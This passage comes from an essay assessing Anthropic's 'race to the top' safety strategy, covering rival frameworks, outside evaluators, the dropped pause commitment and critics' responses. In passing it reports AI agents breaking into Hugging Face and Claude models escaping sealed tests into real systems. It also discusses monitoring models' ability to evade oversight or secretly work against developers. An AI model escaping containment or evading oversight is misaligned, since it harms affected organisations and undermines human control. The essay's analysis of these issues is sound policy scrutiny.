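Anthropic's effect on the race depends on what its founders would have done otherwise, which isn't clear. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have restrained Altman, but they might also have sped up the company's progress on its models, as Amodei had done with GPT-3, and increased its lead. In the race model, a larger lead is safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions.

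Other developers would have existed without Anthropic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of these programmes were far from the frontier, so the survey gives little indication of how soon powerful AI would have arrived without Anthropic.

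Anthropic's existence also made a merger with OpenAI possible, though none happened. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in late 2023, its directors briefly talked to Amodei about merging the companies under his leadership, Reuters reported. A merger would have removed a competitor and put the person many safety advocates trusted most in charge of the leading lab. Altman returned within days, and news of the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees, which probably made later cooperation harder.

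Even the effect of ChatGPT's early release is uncertain. The launch brought a surge of investment, but TIME also credits it with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. If OpenAI had waited until March 2023, governments would have had a few more months before the race began, but might not have used them, since few politicians paid attention to AI before ChatGPT came out.

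## Have Anthropic's safety practices spread to its rivals?

Much of the case for Anthropic depends on whether its rivals have copied its precautions. Amodei believes they have, and wrote in November 2026 that the company's "track record validates the overall strategy". Outsiders can compare the dates of a handful of Anthropic's practices with what rivals did afterwards.

### How a practice would spread

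As Amodei describes it, the race to the top requires only that rival companies want back the people Anthropic's practices attract, even if those companies don't care about safety. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests can benefit everyone without meaning to.

Recruits matter most, since few people can build frontier models and every company is bidding for them. In November 2024, two years before his essay, Amodei told the journalist Eric Newcomer that he asked each recruit to write the company they had turned down a document listing their reasons, and that after five of these "the other company gets really sick of it" (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). He did not name any practice that a rival had adopted for this reason, or any such rival, either then or in his essay.

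Amodei says customers and journalists only sometimes have a similar effect. Customers may leave over a fault that gets in the way of their work, and a newspaper can embarrass a company for doing less than its competitor. Regulation would work differently, because once one company has shown that a practice is practical, lawmakers can require it of every company, including those that would never have lost a recruit over it.

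All of these channels depend on people being able to see the practice and tell it from an imitation. An engineer with two job offers can easily compare the companies' published policies, but can't easily find out whether either company follows its own. If Amodei is right about the mechanism, policies and pledges should spread quickly, while burdensome practices that outsiders can't see should spread slowly or not at all.

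### Published safety frameworks

Anthropic's main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. The policy set out a series of safety levels, loosely modelled on the ones laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and a model that had them would need stronger protections. Anthropic would also pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe.

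Rivals published similar policies after Anthropic did, in an order that fits Amodei's account. The dates would also fit if the rivals were responding to a series of government summits on AI safety.

| Company | Framework published | Time after the RSP | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months | Bletchley Park, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months | Seoul, May 2024 |
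| Meta | February 2025 | 17 months | Paris, February 2025 |

Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. About a week before the meeting, OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and Meta released its own a week before that deadline. Meta probably would not have taken 17 months to write a framework if it had been losing researchers for lack of one.

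METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, also contributed. It had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies, advised Anthropic on the first one and encouraged other developers to write their own. Without Anthropic, it would presumably have kept encouraging other developers, but with no company to cite as an example.

The governments may have taken some of their ideas from Anthropic, however. A few weeks after Anthropic published the RSP, Britain issued guidance for AI companies, and the first practice it recommended was "responsible capability scaling". The companies in Seoul promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. The RSP has the same structure. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea and the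 United Arab Emirates that were not competing with Anthropic for staff. The Seoul commitments are probably the best evidence that Anthropic's example changed what other companies promised, though its influence seems to have come through officials and a nonprofit more than through the job market.

The promises became looser as they spread. OpenAI's framework was the closest to Anthropic's, since OpenAI promised to stop developing any model whose risks remained critical after safeguards. Google DeepMind described its first version as exploratory and planned to put it into effect by early 2025. Meta would restrict a model only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which would let Meta release a dangerous model once a similar one was available elsewhere. Some of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed the deadline.

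Anthropic probably brought OpenAI's framework forward by some months and shaped the standard that governments adopted. Without Anthropic, the Bletchley and Seoul summits would still have pressed companies to publish policies, but those policies might not have contained a commitment to stop.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, Amodei listed safety measures that Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized one of them as "crazy aggressive bio filtering". The filters are separate programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. They use computing power and sometimes block biologists' legitimate questions.

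Anthropic published research on its filtering method in early 2025. That May it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter level of its scaling policy because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI added safeguards over the same months. In April it put a monitor on two new models, o3 and o4-mini, to catch dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. In July it released ChatGPT Agent with the precautions its own framework required for a model with high biological capability.

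Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become good at biology at about the same time, and each company had a policy that specified what to do when this happened, so neither was clearly copying the other. If Anthropic's example helped bring about OpenAI's framework in 2023, Anthropic deserves some indirect credit for what OpenAI did in 2025.

Government testers improved these safeguards too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute attacked the company's protections against biological misuse so that it could strengthen them. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, since no company wants its product to help start an epidemic.

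Companies outside this group did much less. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, v3.2, that it said came close to the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that DeepSeek's documentation mentioned no safety testing before the release, although the company may have tested the model without publishing the results. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, and users can easily remove the guardrails from their copies. Transformer thought v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But filters on Claude don't stop people from misusing a similarly capable model without filters, so they protect the world only if nearly every capable developer uses them.

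### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's influence is clearest in a promise Amodei made on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so that they could watch models being trained and talk to staff. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day.

Altman was clearly responding to Anthropic, but both companies were already under pressure to accept outside scrutiny. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then allowed three researchers, two of them from METR, to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they were first given two days on site and ended up with six. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of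 real organisations. At the end of September, the leading American labs signed the White House accord, which committed them to independent outside auditors. Some outside scrutiny was therefore likely anyway, but Anthropic added a demanding standard, employee-like access, that critics could hold every company to.

Anthropic itself was slow to meet the standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic would pay for the work and that already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

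Anthropic then made concessions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed.

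OpenAI announced its own programme with four assessors on 16 November. The assessors' terms vary a good deal, and most are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
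| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff take part |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

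Safety researchers complained that this was not what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

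In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and called the assessors credible, but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quoted three safety researchers, recently fired by OpenAI, who saw the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and got no good answer. The three have a grievance, since OpenAI fired them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. But anyone can check their complaint against the published terms, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

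When OpenAI explained the programme, it cited its commitments under the White House accord, not Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control. The accord, the lawsuit and the Hugging Face attack would together explain such a modest programme. Anthropic's example explains why Altman had promised more, and why people noticed that OpenAI fell short of his promise.

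### Pressure to loosen standards

Competition can spread weak standards as well as strong ones. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, warned that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning", and that companies would tell themselves they had to cut testing a little short to stay in the race.

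In April 2025, OpenAI added to its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic adopted a similar exception before OpenAI did, in its October 2024 revision of the RSP. The revision promised to delay any model that came close to certain dangerous capabilities until the company had put fixes in place. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger point without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government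 to act. If the timing is evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic's framework, it is equally good evidence that OpenAI copied the exception. More likely, each company's lawyers and managers saw the same problem with promising to stop while others carried on.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the RSP replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", sets of goals that Anthropic would publish and grade itself against. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

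Anthropic said it dropped its promise because of competitors. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that one company stopping while the others raced on would not make the world safer. The blog's writer finds this logic sound, which disturbs him because it means the industry's strongest commitment lasted only until it became a disadvantage. He also notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. He does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates alone can't show that it did.

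In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic from 2024 to 2026, lists the company's dropped commitment to pause unilaterally "under certain conditions" among several safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. He cites an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The commitment was always conditional, and Anthropic had never promised to stop whenever anyone was worried. Zarkesh also credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency.

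Kaplan's reason is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If Anthropic's example influences its rivals, a credible promise to stop should have been among the most valuable examples it could set. Defenders can answer that rivals will copy a policy or an audit but not a pause, because a company that pauses would lose customers to those that continue. That is plausible, but it means the race to the top spreads only safety measures that do little harm to a company's competitive position. Whether such measures are enough depends on how dangerous the next systems turn out to be.

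### A disclosure that began at OpenAI

In the second half of November 2026, OpenAI released figures that frontier labs usually keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, showed how well each of OpenAI's main models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text before any further training.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure the result on text that the model has not seen:

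Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or a perplexity of 2.5. A later model had a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, and was the first to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI tested the models on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so their perplexity on prose would be higher.

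Pachocki expects further leaps in ability when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that all developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after they have improved their ability to understand and monitor AI by a set amount. He conceded that labs use different test data, that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, and that the measure doesn't capture what a model gains after pretraining.

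Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, then called on Anthropic to match OpenAI by publishing its own figures, and quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Microsoft had already followed OpenAI, reporting a loss of 0.819 for its own model on OpenAI's test. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December to publish, because it had just sold shares to the public and securities law restricts what a company can say in the weeks afterwards.

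Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve for the company's models and said he was "responding in kind". He praised OpenAI's disclosure but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply, gives the figures behind his main objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

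| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed on a limit of, say, 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. This is because reinforcement learning improved o1 and o3 a great deal without changing their loss. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 over three successive versions with almost identical losses.

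Kaplan also objected that, under such a limit, developers could adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as good. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims their developers didn't intend. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan wanted labs to track finished models' abilities, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposed that labs wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

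The main objection is sound, and Pachocki had already acknowledged it. It weakens his proposal less than it appears to from the table, because he wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". The examples are also old. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A limit on loss might therefore do a lot in 2027, even though it would have done little in 2024.

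Before Kaplan replied, Zarkesh wrote that there would be "perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism", and that Anthropic itself might find it hard to separate such arguments from its competitive interests. He raised the same suspicion about OpenAI, which may believe a limit on perplexity would suit it. Kaplan's reply fits Zarkesh's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because a disinterested scientist would have made the same points about reinforcement learning.

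This exchange followed the pattern that Amodei describes, with the companies' roles reversed. OpenAI made a disclosure that had a commercial cost, admirers praised it and asked why Anthropic hadn't done the same, and Anthropic did so in under three weeks. Companies evidently copy one another's openness when people are watching. But here the pressure came from Microsoft, OpenAI and many commentators, so the mechanism doesn't need a lab that was founded for safety. Sharing a number is also easier than accepting a limit, and neither company had agreed to a limit by early December.

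### Independent ratings

Outside graders have found that Anthropic's rivals have caught up somewhat. Since December 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has published an AI Safety Index in which a panel of independent experts grades each company. These are the overall grades from the first three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
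|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Anthropic came first or joint first each time, and OpenAI closed the gap in a year. This is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but also with all the companies responding to the same governments, journalists and graders. The institute changed its criteria and some of its experts between editions, so small changes in the results mean little. The experts also had to rely largely on what companies publish or tell them, and documents spread more easily than other practices.

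In existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people, no company, including Anthropic, received better than a D in either 2025 edition. Rivals can't have learned much from Anthropic about a problem that the experts thought it had barely begun to solve. All these grades were given before Anthropic removed its pause commitment.

### What competition leaves out

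Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued in April 2025 against relying on a race to the top. He accepted that competition fixes some faults. When a chatbot becomes unreliable, customers complain and the company hurries to repair it. That spring, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day. Once one company has solved such a problem, the others have to solve it too.

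Adler objected that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. A company that skips an expensive test for dangerous capabilities loses no customers, because customers don't notice the missing test unless something goes badly wrong. He called the challenge of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the adoption problem. One of his examples was Meta's 17-month delay, and he said that if this was a race to the top, it was not a very fast one. He also acknowledged that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had not claimed that the race to the top would be sufficient.

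Employees are part of the answer to Adler. Unlike customers, researchers can often see whether a company has done its tests, and they talk to friends at other labs, which may be why Amodei puts recruits first. But the three researchers OpenAI fired show that insiders take a risk by sharing what they know. Embedded evaluators are also part of the answer, because if METR can report that a company skipped a test, the fault becomes visible and competitive pressure can act on it. This works only if evaluators are free to publish, which is what Anthropic and OpenAI were most reluctant to allow.

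The best reply is that voluntary practices prepare the way for laws, which also bind companies that pressure from recruits or the press could not change. This has happened at least once. In 2025, two years after Anthropic published the RSP, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks, something Meta took 17 months to do. Anthropic supported the law, and Amodei lists this among the things the company did for safety to its own disadvantage. In his November essay, he asked for much more, including compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without human involvement.

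This reply accepts Adler's conclusion that competition alone won't lead companies to safety. The remaining dispute is whether a frontier lab is better placed to win such laws than an advocate with nothing to sell. Anthropic can show legislators that a practice is workable, which an advocate can't, but its rivals can use their money and access to argue that it isn't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. California's law doesn't require outside audits or a pause, so the practices most burdensome for companies are still voluntary there.

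## Have supporters reconsidered as evidence came in?

Between 2025 and the end of 2026, Anthropic's supporters had several occasions to reconsider backing the company. It loosened its main safety promise, two of its researchers left and publicly criticised it, its chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and it sold shares on the stock market. Critics issued specific warnings throughout, and respected members of the AI safety community responded to many of them.

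### The critiques of 2025

In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, the committed opponent mentioned earlier, published a long list of charges against Anthropic's leaders, addressed largely to the company's employees. On LessWrong he had already told them to "stop deferring to Dario on politics".

Several charges concerned the details of Anthropic's safety commitments. The first Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training. A later version dropped this commitment, and Samin found no mention of the change in the change log. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below, and acknowledged this only in a later change log. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the protection against theft by employees that it required at the model's safety level.

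Samin argued that the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust might be unable to dismiss the chief executive. Whether they can depends on an agreement with investors that Anthropic has not published. People familiar with the leaders' thinking had also told him that breaches of the policy hardly mattered, because the leaders did not consult its wording when making decisions. He did not name these people, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

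In 2023 Anthropic promised to act as though controlling advanced AI might be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. In December 2024 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, took one of the company's own experiments as evidence that alignment was not trivial. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the company would be unable to control the technology. Samin's best question was what finding would convince Anthropic that it was in the pessimistic scenario, and what it would then do. He had found no public answer, and Anthropic does not seem to have replied to his list point by point.

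Samin also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required AI companies to have safety plans. By his count, the legislature fully granted five of the company's nine requests and partly granted three, but Anthropic did not formally support the bill. He conceded that other AI companies behaved much worse, but attributed Anthropic's better conduct to its need to look good to its own employees. Any good conduct by the company could be explained this way. He also says that staff objected to the leadership's position on the bill and that the company then softened it, which is some evidence against collective rationalization.

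An earlier complaint had led to a clearer change. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka revealed that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or disclose that they had signed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company would not enforce the agreements against people with safety concerns. He described some of the agreements as unclear, which Habryka called a lie. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it.

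### The dropped promise to pause

Samin had asked employees whether their leaders would keep their promises if doing so meant falling behind competitors. A few months later, in February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that competition was not the only reason. The old policy had also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

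Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time a year earlier and led the revision, defended it on the day it appeared. He had helped invent such policies in 2023, and he wrote that they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give lawmakers something to copy and build agreement about the risks. He said a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He credited the old policy with making Claude's protections against biological and chemical misuse much stronger than they would otherwise have been. But its next level would have required defences against government-backed attackers, and he saw no way to build those in time without halting development, possibly for years.

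Karnofsky considered whether Anthropic should halt anyway. He thought it might make sense if other companies would do the same, or if it would alarm governments into acting, but he expected neither. He thought the company would spend a long time unable to show either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous. It had been in that position for the nine months since it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, because a well-funded trial had not shown that the risk of helping someone build a weapon was high.

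By the standards set out earlier, this is a serious examination of a warning. Karnofsky admitted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed itself to pausing, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He said that some of the language he had helped to write in 2023 was mistaken. He also said that a unilateral pause might one day be the best option, but not what evidence would justify one. If the evidence is likely to stay ambiguous for years, his reasoning would let the company continue through most of the period in which its models became dangerous. He was also defending his own decision, so he was hardly a detached supporter.

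Readers on LessWrong were less forgiving. One wrote that when they complained about Claude 3, Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment, and the one they should hold the company to. Anthropic had now loosened that commitment as well. The company had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, but its employees had presented it as firmer than the assurance at issue in the Claude 3 complaint.

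Another reader said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised how few specific examples he had seen. Critics were also quoting one defender's earlier remarks about the policy. He told them that its value had always depended on governments turning it into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. He said people should therefore expect less of such policies, and that the new version relied on transparency instead. He had openly replaced one reason for supporting the policy with another.

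In the most direct admission, a participant told a longstanding critic that the critic's view of such policies had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about how their own view had been wrong. The critic estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and money had gone into plans built on testing models and making conditional commitments. Others thought this was too high, but it gives an idea of how much people had committed to the approach.

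Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed vindication. He wrote that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and he asked people to notice how often his cynicism proved right. One reader said they would love to give him credit but needed to see where he had called the policy empty in advance. The request was fair, since a critic who claims foresight needs a dated prediction, just as a supporter needs a dated condition.

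### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

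According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under and argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not accuse either company of faking the work. He left two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up that much money makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

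Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that people there "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. He added that the risk from current models was low. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that Anthropic pointed to this last remark when CNN asked for comment, but it misreported Hubinger's estimate as under 10%.

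Few companies have a head of alignment who would write this, and fewer would keep him in the job. Fortune (2026) noted that most such public criticism from departing researchers had been aimed at OpenAI. Hubinger's statement also casts doubt on the assumption, essential to Anthropic's whole case, that a careful lab can be careful enough. Yet he agreed only with Coxon's account of the danger and did not address Coxon's conclusion that companies should not be running this race. "Trying its best" describes Anthropic's effort, not its effect on the world, though he may have thought hard about that effect and left it out of a short post.

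International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told WIRED his colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time". He said they thought Anthropic and its competitors would decide humanity's fate within a year or two. This is closer to the belief that the safest lab must win than to the race to the top. If Coxon understood his colleagues correctly, some employees were at Anthropic for a different reason than the one their chief executive gave the public.

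Coxon's departure is better understood as a warning than as a case of a supporter changing his mind. He had done the same kind of work at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and his public statements do not show that he ever accepted the argument for a safety-focused lab.

### Amodei's call to slow down

By then, some of Anthropic's leaders had endorsed slowing down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to a second Fortune (2026) article. Amodei published his own call four days after Coxon resigned.

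Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He now thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

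His remark about experimenting on bacteria explains why he would oppose a pause in 2023 and favour slowing down now, but it does not account for the months just before. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and did not find it plausible that the other developers would slow down together. By September, Amodei was proposing that companies in democracies agree on limits, with help from their governments.

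New facts can explain much of this. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and Hubinger wrote that AI's contribution to its own development was coming faster than Anthropic had expected. But Karnofsky had already reported in a February post that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching their highest danger threshold for AI research within two years. Amodei named the evidence that led him to reconsider whether the industry could slow down, but he did not revisit whether Anthropic should be at the front of it.

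### Calvin's nine items

In the autumn the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. It would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to make clearer that states would keep an important role. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this response better than a full defence of the draft but still thought Anthropic was asking for too little.

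The draft law was the last of the nine items on Nathan Calvin's list of complaints. Amodei's answers in October fall into three groups.

| Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for slowing down |
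| The dropped commitment to pause; a second, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models used inside the company | The company needs flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later retracted, that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfigured tests; the remark about doing safety from second place; the draft law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. It had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. He thought the delay had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. Competitors promoted their own models by pointing out how strict Anthropic's biological filters were. Anthropic also refused to sell to companies controlled from China, and in February it took a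 public position in a dispute with the Pentagon that could have seriously damaged the company. He argued that these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's list.

Mowshowitz agreed that they were costly, but thought outside pressure had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. He was delighted that Amodei had answered a critic directly and at length.

Few chief executives would do the same, and Amodei conceded a third of the list. The sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't care only about money, but they do little to answer Calvin's first four items, which concern speed. A company can give up a lot of revenue for safety while its research helps bring powerful AI closer. Delaying the release of Mythos kept it from the public but not from Anthropic's own researchers. If those four activities were ordinary business before September, the next question was whether they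 should remain so after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down.

Some of Anthropic's conduct changed soon after the public criticism. In his November essay, Amodei opposed broad federal override of state laws and wrote that states should be free to go further than Washington in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm, as Mowshowitz noted in his commentary. Cimino said the company had held a narrow view of federal override since 2024, so this may have been more a correction of a badly drafted bill than a change of mind.

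### Six weeks and fourteen days

The November essay also contained two voluntary limits. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's statement on the larger one to LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

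One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause announced so publicly would be egregious and that somebody inside would expose it. METR's staff at Anthropic could in principle settle the question, though the commenters did not mention them.

RogerDearnaley, the most thorough defender in the thread, pointed out that the company had also moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. He then argued that it was right not to stop. If powerful AI had an 80% chance of going well when built by Anthropic and a 60% chance when built by anyone else, stopping alone would increase the risk. But this comparison assumes that Anthropic's decision determines who builds it. If the company has only a one in five chance of being first, staying in the race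 lowers the risk by four percentage points instead of twenty, minus any risk it adds by speeding up its rivals.

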